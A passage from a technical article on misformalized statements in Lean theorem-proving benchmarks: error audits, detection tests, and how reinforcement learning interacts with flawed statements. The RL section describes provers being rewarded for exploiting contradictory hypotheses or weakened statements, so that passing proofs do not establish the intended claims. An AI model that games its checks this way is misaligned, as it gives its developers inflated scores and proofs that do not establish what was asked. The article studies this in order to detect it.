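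Tao considers this a minor delay because the error would have surfaced when someone tried to use the lemma. The numbers in the plan support this. With ε = 1/*n*, the final step needs a certain product to be at least about 1 + 3.01ε. The intended lemma gives roughly 1 + 3.37ε, which is enough. The faulty lemma lowers this by 4.03ε, to about 1 − 0.67ε, so the final step would have failed. As Tao notes, this safeguard works only if the final theorem is stated correctly. It also requires a later step that uses the result, which a benchmark problem doesn't have.

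Earlier on 9 January, Aristotle had exposed a too-strong lemma in another part of the same project. The lemma concerned a product that approximates *n*! and consists of numbers close to *n*, each repeated *M* times. According to the lemma, a small prime divides this product at most *M* log *n* more times than it divides *n*!. Aristotle disproved it with *n* = *M* = 9 and the prime 2. The product is then 8⁹, which contains 27 factors of 2, while 9! contains 7. The difference of 20 exceeds 9 log 9, which is about 19.8. Tao recognized within three hours that the bound should have been *M* log *n*/log 2, which is about 28.5 in this case. The error was in the mathematics and did not involve default values.

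### The case for default values

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out the standard defence in July 2020 in *Division by zero in type theory: a FAQ*. Lean's division agrees with ordinary division when the denominator is nonzero and returns 0 otherwise. Defining such a function creates no contradiction. The condition that the denominator is nonzero appears in the theorems that need it instead of in the definition of division. For example, multiplying both sides of 1/0 = 0 by 0 doesn't prove that 1 = 0, because the rule (*a*/*b*) · *b* = *a* requires a proof that *b* ≠ 0.

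Default values also save work. The identity (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *a*/*c* + *b*/*c* holds for every *c*, so nobody has to prove *c* ≠ 0 before using it. Mathlib's change-of-variables formula for integrals needs no check that the function is integrable, because both sides are 0 when it isn't. With Agda's approach, even 1/(2/3 + 4/5) requires proofs that 3, 5 and the sum are nonzero.

This answers the worry that default values make Lean unsound, and it works well for authors who know the conventions and add the conditions their theorems need. It works less well for machine translation, because the informal text usually leaves the condition out and type checking does not flag the omission. A human reviewer who compares `b^2 - 4 * b + 5` in Lean with *b*² − 4*b* + 5 in the problem then sees a perfect match. In *divide by zero*, Wayne defends 1/0 = 0 for theorem provers but warns that what suits a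 theorem prover need not suit a programming language. Programmers want an error message when a program divides by zero, and people who rely on machine-written statements have much the same interest.

A stricter notation for benchmark statements could supply that message. If subtraction of natural numbers required a proof that the result isn't negative, Lean would have rejected problem 5164 at *b* = 1. If division required a proof that the result is whole, Lean would have rejected the exponent 3/2. These proofs would be less work in a benchmark than in a library, since a competition problem contains only a few such expressions. Automated checks for missing conditions look for the same errors without changing the notation. But the required proof would show only that the expression has its usual meaning, and a translator could make the proof possible by adding the wrong condition. In problem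 5164, requiring *b* ≥ 4 would satisfy the rule but still produce the faulty set {5, 10, 17, …}.

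## How common are the two kinds of error?

Reviewers who read two widely used benchmarks in full found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F and 32% of those in ProofNet. None of the audits discussed here sorted its errors into statements that are too weak and statements that are too strong, so it is harder to say how common each kind is. The closest evidence comes from miniF2F, where simplified statements outnumber unprovable ones by about ten to one.

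### Benchmarks that people read in full

To produce a corrected version of miniF2F, Ospanov and colleagues compared all 488 problems with their Lean versions and, where necessary, with the original competition texts. The informal and formal versions disagreed for more than half of the problems. In some cases the error was in the informal text, which, for example, left out an answer that the Lean version included.

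The researchers classed 16 of the benchmark's Lean statements as unprovable (about 3%), 88 as simplified and 81 as excessively simplified (together about 35%). One unprovable statement, about cube roots, is false because mathlib's power function makes the cube root of −8 equal to 1. The researchers confirmed that it is false with a formal counterexample. The simplified statements typically left out part of the problem, added a helpful assumption or covered only non-negative numbers. The excessively simplified statements had a very different goal from the original.

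"Simplified" here means easier to prove, which is not quite the same as too weak. miniF2F certainly contains statements that are too weak. In one problem, the task is to find the maximum of an expression, which is 112, but the Lean version asks only for a proof that the expression never exceeds 112. That would still be provable with 113 in place of 112. However, two of the examples that Ospanov and colleagues label as simplified look faithful:

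- One statement writes log₂ 80 as log 80/log 2, which is how mathlib defines it. The corrected version uses mathlib's own notation for log₂. Three provers failed on it, but it means the same thing.
- Another contains an equation with three fractions and assumes that the denominators are not 0, as any reader would. The corrected version drops these assumptions, so it also covers cases where Lean evaluates 1/0 as 0. It is still true, but it is now slightly too strong.

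The ratio of 169 simplified statements to 16 unprovable ones is therefore only a rough guide to which kind of error is more common. The 16 also exclude any statements that are too strong but true. Still, the two groups would be the same size only if more than 150 of the 169 were faithful.

Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries (31.8%) in the published Lean 4 versions of ProofNet. They went through the benchmark three times. Each time they read every statement, ran a prover and checked whether its proofs exploited a flaw, and searched for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. This procedure can expose both statements that are too weak and ones that are too strong, but they report only the total number of mistakes.

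### What automated checks certify

Ammanamanchi and colleagues covered far more statements by running automated checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks. The checkers produced 4,833 findings on 10,318 problems. Dividing one total by the other does not give the share of faulty statements, because a single statement can produce several findings and some statements are counted more than once. Seven of the 13 versions are versions of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same statements divided differently into training and test sets.

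Most findings are only warnings. For instance, the checkers flag a division when they cannot prove that the denominator is nonzero, even if the statement includes that condition in a form they can't detect. The researchers labeled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 13 were false alarms. Even when a condition is missing, its absence may not affect whether the theorem is true.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe 398 of the findings as certified by machine. They count counterexamples and axioms separately, which leaves 120 others.

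| Certified finding | Number | Usual effect on the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | 79 | too strong, or incomparable with the intended claim |
| Axiom in the problem file | 199 | too weak, because a proof can cite the axiom |
| Other, presumably mostly vacuous theorems | 120 | too weak |

All 199 axioms are in ProverBench, so half of the certified findings come from one benchmark's use of axioms. An axiom is a proposition that Lean accepts without proof. One example asserts that −1 < −*a*/(1 + *a*) whenever *a* > −1. This is true, because the right-hand side equals 1/(1 + *a*) − 1. The axiom lets the prover skip a step, but it doesn't make the theorem vacuous or unprovable. The researchers still count it as a certified finding, which they define as proof that a theorem is vacuous or unprovable.

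A counterexample proves that the formal statement is false, but the translation could still be faithful, because the original problem may be false too. Counterexamples are also fairly rare. The checkers found 55 among the 5,560 problems in FormalMath, five among the 325 in ProverBench and five among the 371 in the original ProofNet, or about 1% to 1.5% of each.

### Why audits undercount weakened statements

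A program can confirm a counterexample, or a contradiction among a theorem's hypotheses, without knowing what the author meant. But most weakened statements are true theorems with consistent hypotheses. Nothing in the Lean file shows that they are wrong, so someone has to compare them with the intended claim. An audit that counts only errors that a program has confirmed therefore includes many of the false statements but few of the weakened ones beyond those with contradictory hypotheses.

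ProofNet gives an idea of the size of this gap. Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked one of the two versions that Poiroux and colleagues started from. The automated checkers certified five defects in it, all counterexamples, while Poiroux and colleagues found 118 faulty entries.

The checkers also miss false statements. They found at most five counterexamples in any version of miniF2F, whereas Ospanov and colleagues identified 16 unprovable statements. A search through small integers and short lists is unlikely to refute a statement about cube roots. The checkers miss many more of the simplified statements. People found 169 of these, but no version of miniF2F has more than eight certified defects other than counterexamples.

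Corrections over time also seem to favor errors that make a statement unprovable. An early Lean 4 version of miniF2F, from November 2023, had 13 certified defects, including five statements with counterexamples. A later version from the same maintainer has no statements with counterexamples but still has six of the other eight defects. Kimina Prover's developers reported correcting five miniF2F statements, all of them unprovable. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that people notice errors mainly when a proof fails. If so, the errors left in an old benchmark would mostly be statements that are too weak.

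Even proving every statement does not solve this problem. Ospanov and colleagues provide proofs for all the statements in their corrected miniF2F, which should rule out false ones, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues report three counterexamples in each of its two versions. A theorem cannot have both a valid proof and a counterexample, so one of these reports must be wrong, unless they describe different releases. The other five certified defects in each version are easier to reconcile with the proofs, because a vacuous theorem can also be proved.

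### Errors in machine translations

Many newer benchmark statements come from models that try again when Lean reports an error. Dai, Yan and Lin (2026), in *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, examined whether this feedback corrects errors of meaning or only errors that prevent a statement from type-checking. They had DeepSeek V4-Pro translate 186 problems from the corrected ProofNet, first in a single attempt and then with up to three retries. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, compared the results with reference translations.

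| Result | Single attempt | With retries |
|---|---|---|
| Type-checks and has the right meaning | 95 | 131 |
| Type-checks but has the wrong meaning | 16 | 10 |
| Has the right meaning but doesn't type-check | 61 | 41 |
| Has the wrong meaning and doesn't type-check | 14 | 4 |

Most of the improvement came from translations that already had the right meaning but had failed to type-check. The number of well-formed statements with the wrong meaning fell from 16 to 10, and two other methods that use Lean's type-checking result left 11. None of these reductions was statistically significant. The share of type-checking statements with the wrong meaning fell from about 14% to 7%, partly because many more correct statements now type-checked.

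With retries, 14 of the 16 original errors of meaning disappeared and eight new ones appeared, so the net change was small. Dai and colleagues describe the 14 as rescued, but Lean's feedback is very unlikely to have rescued them, because those statements already type-checked and Lean had no errors to report. The more likely causes are differences between the two runs, such as in the prompt, or inconsistent verdicts from the judge.

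Four of the eight new errors came from translations that originally had the wrong meaning and also didn't type-check. The feedback helped the model fix the type error but not the meaning. Lean would have rejected the original statements, but it accepted the repaired ones, so the error in meaning was no longer visible.

The two errors that persisted were in the reference translations. One exercise is to prove that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* is never an integer. The reference version adds the same fraction, 1/(*n* + 2), *n* times. The result is *n*/(*n* + 2), which lies between 0 and 1 for every positive *n*, so there is almost nothing to prove. The other exercise is to prove that a polynomial *p* is a zero divisor, meaning that some nonzero polynomial multiplied by *p* gives 0, exactly when some nonzero constant *b* satisfies *bp* = 0. The reference version replaces "*p* is a zero divisor" with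 "*p* divides 0", which is true of every polynomial. It therefore implies that a suitable *b* always exists, which is false for *p* = 1. So after three rounds of correction, the benchmark still contained at least one statement that was much too easy and one that was false.

These counts depend on how the translations are judged. A second judging method, which compares the structure of two statements, gave success rates 26 to 37 percentage points lower for the three translation methods that use Lean's verdict. Dai and colleagues attribute much of the difference to correct translations that had to be reworded for Lean to accept them.

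The counts also do not show whether the faulty statements were too weak or too strong. Ospanov and colleagues provide a little evidence for the older translator Herald. Of its failures on the test half of miniF2F, 12.5% had missing assumptions, which usually make a theorem too strong, and 3.75% had additional assumptions, which make it too weak. The benchmark itself shows the reverse pattern. But the largest category of Herald's failures, at 17.5%, covers wrong, missing or incomplete statements and could include errors of either kind.

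FormalMath also began as machine translations. Its developers put these through automated filters, including an attempt to disprove each statement, and human reviewers then kept 72.09% of the statements that passed. This retention rate doesn't measure the accuracy of the published benchmark, in which Ammanamanchi and colleagues still found the 55 counterexamples and another 86 certified defects.

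### How the errors change scores

False statements lower a benchmark score, though not always by much. In the experiment with 20 unprovable statements, one prover solved only three of them after they were corrected, and the other solved only two.

Weakened statements raise provers' pass rates. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the provers they tested had lower pass rates on the corrected ProofNet than on the original.

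miniF2F shows both effects within one benchmark. The table gives results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, with 32 attempts per problem, before and after Ospanov and colleagues corrected the statements.

| Group in the original benchmark | Problems | Solved before correction | Solved after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 16 | 0 | 6 |
| Simplified | 88 | 70 | 60 |
| Excessively simplified | 81 | 66 | 44 |

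The prover gained six problems from the first group and lost 32 from the other two groups. Its overall score fell from about 76% to about 71%, so the original benchmark had made it look better than it was. Some of the loss probably came from corrections that made a statement harder to work with in Lean without changing its meaning, as with the logarithms.

On average, correcting an unprovable statement raised this prover's score by 0.38 of a problem, while correcting a simplified one lowered it by 0.19. The simplified statements had the larger total effect only because there were many more of them.

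This balance changes as provers improve. For the stronger Goedel-V2, the corresponding figures are 0.56 and 0.15. A prover that could solve every faithful problem would lose a full point for each false statement and gain nothing from each weakened one, because it could solve the original too. Its proofs of the weakened statements would still fail to establish the intended claims.

The distortion is larger when a system must translate the problem as well as prove it, as the 34.8% success rate for the whole process on miniF2F has already shown. A newer combination, the Kimina translator with Goedel-V2, did better. On the test half, it produced accepted proofs for 77.5% of the problems, but the figure fell to 49.2% when Ospanov and colleagues excluded theorems that oversimplified the original problem. More than a third of the accepted proofs therefore did not solve the problem as set.

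On the corrected benchmark, the same combination of models produced accepted proofs for 74.2% of the problems and proofs that counted for 69.7%. The share of accepted proofs that failed to count fell from over a third to about 6%. The informal texts now matched what the researchers required the system to prove, and they also included the answers. In a second corrected version, which withholds the answers as the competitions did, the system produced proofs that counted for 61.5% of the problems.

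## Which tests find statements that are too weak?

The tests range from scans of the Lean file, which cost almost nothing, to review by mathematicians, which costs several dollars a statement. The cheap tests find false statements and a few special kinds of weak ones. An ordinary weakened statement is true and has consistent hypotheses, so a test can recognize it only with outside information about the intended claim.

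### Scanning the file

An unused variable is one simple sign that a statement may be wrong. The checkers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote flag any variable that a statement introduces and never mentions again. In their example, a problem from a 2024 competition introduces a natural number *n* and then states that 100 is the least element of a set that doesn't depend on *n*. The variable may be a harmless leftover, or a condition on *n* may be missing.

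Once there is a proof, Lean can also warn that the proof never uses one of the hypotheses, which is more informative. The exercise about normal Sylow subgroups can be proved by taking *p* = 1, without using the hypothesis that the group has 312 elements. The circular theorem about arithmetic sequences can be proved without using the equation for the sums. Anyone who knows these exercises would find it odd that these hypotheses go unused.

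But faithful statements can have unused hypotheses too. Axler's Exercise 3.8 assumes that *V* is finite-dimensional, but a proof that relies on mathlib's theorem about complements never uses the assumption. And many weakened statements need all their hypotheses. One example is the triangle inequality without its equality cases, where readers can't tell from the proof that half the problem is missing.

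Some of the other checkers look for the default values that Lean gives to undefined expressions. When such a checker finds a division *a*/*b*, it tries to prove *b* ≠ 0 from the hypotheses with three of Lean's automated commands. One looks for the exact condition among the hypotheses, one simplifies, and one does linear arithmetic, so a hypothesis 0 < *b* is enough. If all three fail, the checker prints a warning. For a subtraction *a* − *b* of natural numbers, it tries to prove *b* ≤ *a*. In FormalMath's problem 5164, that means proving 4*b* ≤ *b*² for every positive *b*. This is false for *b* = 1, so the warning is justified.

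According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the commands prove about 60% of the conditions that hold, and the rest produce false alarms. A typical false alarm occurs when a variable's type contains only positive numbers but the checker treats the variable as an ordinary real number. The researchers therefore had language models review the warnings. GPT-5.2 judged 81.8% of the 55 hand-labeled ProverBench warnings correctly, a modest gain over the 76% that would result from keeping every warning. GPT-5.2 also dismissed seven genuine warnings, which is hard to reconcile with the report that filtering ProverBench with the same model preserved every known true positive.

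A warning doesn't show whether the statement is too weak or too strong, because that depends on where the expression occurs. The checkers also cover only the expressions on their list. None checks for the divisors of 0, an expression that made one FormalMath problem vacuous.

If a translator misspells a name or forgets to declare it, Lean may silently add a new variable with that name and accept the statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the easy precaution of turning this feature off for benchmarks, so that the mistake causes an error when the statement is written.

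### Trying to prove the negation or a contradiction

The negation test is a search for a disproof, so it finds only false statements. A true statement passes however weak it is.

*FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes using this test to build the FormalMath benchmark. The paper's example is a formal statement that a certain set of numbers is exactly {6, 9, 15}, which the prover refuted by showing that 7 is also in the set. The test removed 1.6% of the initial translations, or about 5% of those that had passed the earlier filters. It missed at least the 55 false statements that the later audit refuted.

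The vacuity test keeps the hypotheses and replaces the conclusion with `False`. For the FormalMath problem about divisors, it looks like this:

```lean
theorem vacuity_test (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) : False := by
  exact absurd (ha 0) (by simp)
```

The same one-line proof as before succeeds, so the theorem is vacuous. In 2024, the developers of the first DeepSeek-Prover used this test to clean their training data, discarding any machine-translated statement if their model could prove `False` from its hypotheses.

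The idea is older than language models. Hardware engineers use programs called model checkers to verify that a chip design satisfies a formula about its behavior. A formula such as "every request is eventually granted" holds trivially if the design never issues a request. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in 1997 that about 20% of formulas typically passed trivially during the first runs on a new design, and that each such pass pointed to a real problem. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later generalized the test for trivial passes. They replace one part of a formula with "true" or "false", depending on the part's polarity, to make the whole formula stronger. If the stronger formula still passes, that part didn't affect the original result.

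In a Lean theorem, the conclusion has positive polarity, so the replacement is `False`, which gives the vacuity test. A hypothesis has negative polarity, so the replacement is `True`, which amounts to deleting it and trying the proof again. This finds unused hypotheses more reliably than Lean's warning does, because an automated command can include a hypothesis in a proof that doesn't need it.

Contradictory hypotheses are not always an error. A faithful statement of the theorem that no rational number has the square 2 can take *q*² = 2 as its hypothesis and `False` as its conclusion. The vacuity test tries to derive `False` from the hypotheses, which in this case is the same as trying to prove the theorem.

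The test also misses many contradictions. The version by Ammanamanchi and colleagues relies on simplification and linear arithmetic, so it can miss a contradiction that takes an idea to find. A stronger prover finds more, but its failure to find one doesn't show that the hypotheses are consistent. To show that, someone has to prove that a particular example satisfies them. For the CombiBench problem about periodic words, one could take *n* = 1 and the word *aabaab*…, whose shortest period is 3. One would then have to prove in Lean that no number below 3 is a period of this word. The proof would get stuck at 0 because the statement lacks the condition that would exclude it.

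### Language-model judges

A language model can compare the formal statement with the original text, so in principle it can find any kind of error. This check is also cheap. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested several models on 92 problems, most with known defects, and asked six questions about each problem, one for each category of error. The cheapest run cost $0.48, and the most expensive cost $13.71, which is about 15 cents per problem.

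GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning found 91% of the labeled errors (its recall), but only 24% of the errors it reported were real (its precision). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a recall of 87% and a precision of 30%. GPT-5.2 was right in 54.6% of its 552 answers. These rates imply that about 85 of the 552 questions concerned a real error, so always answering "no error" would have been right about 85% of the time. Precision would be lower in a collection with fewer errors. If one question in 20 concerned a real error, only about one in 12 of GPT-5.2's reports would be correct.

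This scoring is a little harsh. A model that notices a real defect but reports it under two categories gets one of the answers wrong, although a reviewer would find either report useful. Since most of the problems were defective, the test also provides little evidence of how often a judge would flag a sound one.

The results for individual categories matter more for weakened statements. The researchers report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The two models scored about 0.5 on missing or incorrect conditions, slightly higher on wrong definitions, and 0.18 and 0.15 on what the researchers call formalization errors. According to the instructions, that last category includes dropped parts of the goal and contradictory hypotheses, both of which make a statement weaker.

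Yu and colleagues used a stricter procedure for FormalMath. Each of several models translated the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compared the result with the original problem. A statement was kept only if it passed every model's check. This removed about two thirds of the Lean statements that had type-checked, but human reviewers still rejected more than a quarter of the statements that reached them. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but passing every check is weaker evidence if the models all miss the same errors.

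### Comparison with a trusted version

If someone has already written a correct formal version, a prover can try to derive each statement from the other. BEq, an equivalence measure by Liu and colleagues, works this way, as does BEq+, a version by Poiroux and colleagues that needs no language model.

Both measures restrict the available commands and require the derivation to use the statement being compared. Without these restrictions, the mistyped theorem that *a* + *a* is even could pass as equivalent to the theorem that the sum of two even integers is even, because a search would find the second theorem in mathlib.

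BEq+ first checks whether the assumed theorem proves the target directly. If not, it matches the two conclusions and tries to derive the assumed theorem's hypotheses from those of the target. If that also fails, it establishes the assumed theorem's conclusion as an extra fact and tries to prove the target from there. In the example, the extra fact would be that *a* + *a* is even, which doesn't help prove that *a* + *b* is even.

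Liu and colleagues tested BEq on 200 pairs of statements, 70 of which experts had labeled equivalent. BEq accepted 51 of the 70 and none of the other 130. In a further evaluation of 580 translations, it again accepted no wrong ones. When all of Lean's proof commands were allowed, up to three wrong pairs got through in the original test. That is few, but the prover was a 20-billion-parameter model from 2024. A stronger prover could prove many textbook theorems outright, so restricting the proof commands matters more as provers improve.

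The test also rejects many correct translations. Liu and colleagues examined the 19 equivalent pairs that BEq missed. In nine, the two statements represented the same objects differently, for example as a set in one and as a type in the other. In the other ten, the model failed to find the derivation. In a larger collection, BEq+ accepted 48.3% of the correct translations, compared with 30.9% for a simpler version that used only a library search. That rate is high enough to compare two translation systems, but a reviewer can't assume that a rejected statement is wrong.

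A candidate is probably too weak if the prover can derive it from the trusted version but not the reverse, and probably too strong if only the reverse derivation succeeds. None of the other automated tests distinguishes true statements that are too weak from those that are too strong. The results of Liu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how reliable this test is. With the same commands and number of attempts, 78 pairs passed when one direction was enough and 51 when both were necessary. Of the 27 pairs that passed only the one-direction test, 22 were inequivalent and five were equivalent pairs for which the prover had missed a derivation.

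These comparisons depend on the trusted version, because if it is too weak, a faithful translation looks too strong. New problems usually have no trusted version. One substitute is to generate many translations and choose the one that agrees best with the others. Poiroux and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on ProofNet from 31.0% to 45.1% by sampling 50 translations, discarding those that didn't type-check and selecting among the rest. Choosing by agreement removes occasional errors, but if every translation copies *b*² − 4*b* + 5 symbol by symbol into the natural numbers, they will all be wrong in the same way.

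### Test lemmas

Programmers test a function by running it on inputs with known answers, and a formal definition can be tested the same way. Tsoukalas and colleagues did this when they applied AlphaProof Nexus to the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which lists the first terms of each sequence along with known and conjectured properties. A language model translated 492 open conjectures into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the system had to prove "test lemmas" stating that the formal definition produces the first few terms in the encyclopedia.

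The formula from problem 5164 shows how this works. Treated as a sequence, *b*² − 4*b* + 5 begins 2, 1, 2, 5, 10. The tests might be:

```lean
def f (b : ℕ) : ℕ := b ^ 2 - 4 * b + 5

example : f 1 = 2 := by decide
example : f 5 = 10 := by decide
```

Here `decide` makes Lean check the claim by calculation. The first test fails, which exposes the truncated subtraction, and the second passes. If the author had tested only *b* = 4 and *b* = 5, they would have missed the error.

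Test lemmas thus catch an error in a definition if it affects one of the tested values, whether the error would make the theorem too weak or too strong. They don't test the conjecture itself. Suppose an OEIS entry conjectures that a sequence contains infinitely many primes, but the conjecture is formalized as the claim that it contains at least one. Every test lemma about the sequence would pass, and the prover could prove the weakened conjecture by finding a single prime. AlphaProof Nexus found proofs for 44 conjectures that, according to a manual review, were correctly formalized and previously unproven. The review was necessary because the tests could not have established that the conjectures were correctly formalized.

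Examples can also test a hypothesis. A constant function would not expose the faulty definition of a limit, in which one δ must work for every ε, because it satisfies that definition. The function *f*(*x*) = *x* would expose it, because its limit at 0 is 0 but this cannot be proved from the faulty definition. Good examples include both typical and edge cases, and choosing them takes some knowledge of what the author meant.

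### Using the result

Applying a lemma in a larger project tests it further. Tao expected this to catch the lemma with the rounded exponent. If a lemma is too weak, the step that relies on it fails. If it is vacuous, nobody can apply it, because that would require proving its contradictory hypotheses. A false lemma is caught earlier, when someone tries to prove it. So a lemma that someone has both proved and used is probably about right.

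This protection has gaps. A lemma may be too weak in a way that doesn't affect the later proof, though this does no harm within the project. A wrong definition is more serious. If the lemma and the later proof share it, both can pass the proof checker and still be about the wrong thing. Other people may also build on the lemma before anyone discovers the error. Tao points out that human formalizers may notice when a lemma is suspiciously easy to prove or has an odd form, whereas automated tools may not.

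A final theorem or a benchmark problem has no later step to test it, but deriving a well-known consequence from it can sometimes provide one. In the exercise about groups with 312 elements, 312 = 2³ · 3 · 13, so a Sylow subgroup for any of these primes is neither trivial nor the whole group. If one of them is normal, the group is not simple, because a simple group has no normal subgroups except itself and the trivial one. A faithful version of the exercise therefore implies in a few lines that no group with 312 elements is simple. The faulty version doesn't imply this, because it allows *p* = 1, which gives only the trivial subgroup. As with BEq, the derivation has to use the theorem, since a strong prover could otherwise prove the consequence from scratch.

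This method can catch an ordinary weakened statement without a trusted formal version. But someone has to choose a consequence that depends on the missing part and state that consequence correctly. Consequences cover everything in a theorem only if together they are as strong as the theorem, and then they are just as hard to state.

### Reading the statement

So a person has to read the final statement and its definitions. For FormalMath, Yu and colleagues recruited 12 reviewers at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medalists. The review took 22 days and cost $6.89 per statement, about 45 times what the most expensive language-model judge cost per problem in the 92-problem test. The reviewers found many errors that the automated filters had missed, but they missed the same 55 false statements.

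Careful readers can overlook a missing condition even when they are looking for one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave their language-model judges instructions with worked examples, which the researchers say they verified by hand. One example is a Lean version of a linear algebra exercise, which states that a subspace *U* of an inner product space *V* equals *V* if and only if the zero vector is the only vector orthogonal to all of *U*. The researchers present this as an example with all necessary hypotheses.

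The statement is false in infinite dimensions, which the Lean version allows. Let *V* be the space of real sequences whose squares have a finite sum, and let *U* be the subspace of sequences with only finitely many nonzero terms. Only the zero sequence is orthogonal to all of *U*, but the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, … is in *V* and not in *U*. A search through small integers would not find this counterexample. Because the statement is too strong, a failed proof would at least give someone a reason to recheck it. If a reader overlooked a weakened statement, no failed proof would prompt a second look.

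Reviewers are more likely to notice that a statement is too weak if they also read its proof. A reviewer may accept "for some *p*" at first glance but is unlikely to miss a proof that begins by setting *p* = 1. Reading proofs revealed that "density" was ambiguous in two Erdős problems. It is practical to read every proof for a handful of results. With thousands of accepted proofs, reviewers could start with those that are unexpectedly short or don't use every hypothesis.

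The table shows which errors each test can find. "Sometimes" means that the test can miss the error even when it works as designed.

| Test | False statement | Too strong but true | Vacuous | Too weak, with consistent hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis unused in the proof | no | no | sometimes | sometimes |
| Unguarded division or subtraction | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes |
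| Negation test | yes, if the prover finds a disproof | no | no | no |
| Vacuity test | no | no | yes, if the prover finds the contradiction | no |
| Language-model judge | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes |
| Two-way implication | yes, with a correct reference | yes, with a correct reference | yes, with a correct reference | yes, with a correct reference |
| Test lemmas | if a tested value is wrong | if a tested value is wrong | if a tested example fails | if a tested value is wrong |
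| Later use | no | no | yes | if the later proof needs the missing part |
| Human reading | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes |

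## What does a prover learn from wrong statements in reinforcement learning?

Developers may train an RL prover on millions of machine-translated statements, far more than people can read, so some misformalizations will reach the prover. The effect of each one depends mostly on how often the prover can prove it. The prover learns almost nothing from a false statement or from one it can always prove. Flawed statements matter most when the prover finds the flaw in only some of its attempts.

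### From a verdict to a change in the model

Suppose first that the statements are fixed and the model writes only the proofs. In a common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each statement several times. Each attempt gets a reward, for example 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then compares the attempt with the rest of its group by computing an advantage:

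advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √(1/8 · 7/8) = √7/8. The successful attempt has an advantage of (7/8)/(√7/8) = √7, or about 2.65, and each failed attempt has an advantage of −1/√7, or about −0.38. The table gives the results for other groups of eight.

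| Accepted proofs out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted proof | Advantage of each rejected proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

In the top and bottom rows, every attempt gets the same reward, so no attempt is better than the average. The formula then gives 0/0, and training programs either treat this as 0 or discard the group.

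A false statement always falls in the top row, so the prover learns nothing from its eight attempts. The mistyped theorem that *a* + *a* is even would soon fall in the bottom row, because almost any attempt proves it.

The FormalMath problem about divisors could fall anywhere in between. Its hypotheses contradict each other at *n* = 0. Suppose seven attempts use the intended counting argument and fail, while the eighth happens to substitute 0 and reaches the contradiction. Training strongly reinforces the eighth attempt and discourages the other seven, even if one of them was nearly complete. If one of the seven had completed the counting argument, it would have received the same advantage as the eighth.

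GRPO limits how much a single update can change the model. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a variant called DAPO to train a prover with 7 billion parameters. With its settings, a token in an accepted proof gets no further reinforcement from that proof once training has made the token 28% more likely than it was when the model wrote the proof. A contradiction found by luck therefore can't come to dominate the model's proofs in one update, but later successes can reinforce it again.

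A false statement can still affect training if the reward depends on more than whether Lean accepts the proof. Many developers add a small reward for output in the right format. Suppose all eight attempts to prove a false statement fail and one is also badly formatted. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the formatting reward, so the badly formatted attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 however small that reward is. The prover then learns about formatting from the false statement. Ji and colleagues' method avoids this by using a group of attempts only if it contains at least one valid proof and at least one invalid one.

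### What a pass-rate filter removes

A prover learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical results, so developers often remove statements likely to produce such groups. Ji and colleagues took problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, and translated them into Lean with the Kimina translator. They had the prover attempt each statement eight times and kept those with a pass rate between 1/8 and 1/2. This left about 3,800 statements for a prover based on Kimina's model and 1,700 for one based on DeepSeek's.

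The filter removes every false statement, because its pass rate is 0. It also removes most statements that are trivially easy. What happens to a weakened or vacuous statement depends on how easily the prover finds the flaw. If attempts are independent, the number of successes in eight attempts follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

| Probability that one attempt succeeds | Chance that the filter keeps the statement |
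|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 25% | 87% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 75% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.5% |

A vacuous theorem is thus most likely to stay in the training set if its contradiction takes some effort to find. These are also the theorems that reward a prover for getting better at finding contradictions.

The filter can make vacuous theorems more common in the training set. Suppose that 1,000 translations include 900 faithful statements, 50 false ones and 50 vacuous ones, and that the prover finds the contradiction in a vacuous one in a quarter of its attempts. The filter keeps about 44 of the vacuous statements and none of the false ones. If it drops all but 300 of the faithful statements as too hard or too easy, the vacuous share rises from 5% to about 13%. If the prover found the contradiction in nearly every attempt, the filter would instead remove almost all of the vacuous statements.

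The range also applies only to the prover before training. Ji and colleagues made 24 attempts at each statement during training, so a single success among them had an advantage of √23, or about 4.8. They report that the prover increasingly solved some statements on every attempt. Such statements stop contributing to training, and so does a vacuous theorem once the prover finds its contradiction every time. But by then the prover may have learned a method that works on other defective statements.

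### Is a proof of the wrong statement bad practice?

The case for tolerating misformalizations is that an accepted proof is valid mathematics even when the formal statement differs from the intended one. The Lean version of the 1983 olympiad problem leaves out the equality cases, but proving the inequality is still good practice with polynomials. A translation that drops a condition may turn one true theorem into another that is just as instructive. The prover has still done its training task, which is to prove the formal statement. For a prover that must learn Lean's commands and a large library, a varied set of imperfect exercises may well be better than a small set of perfect ones.

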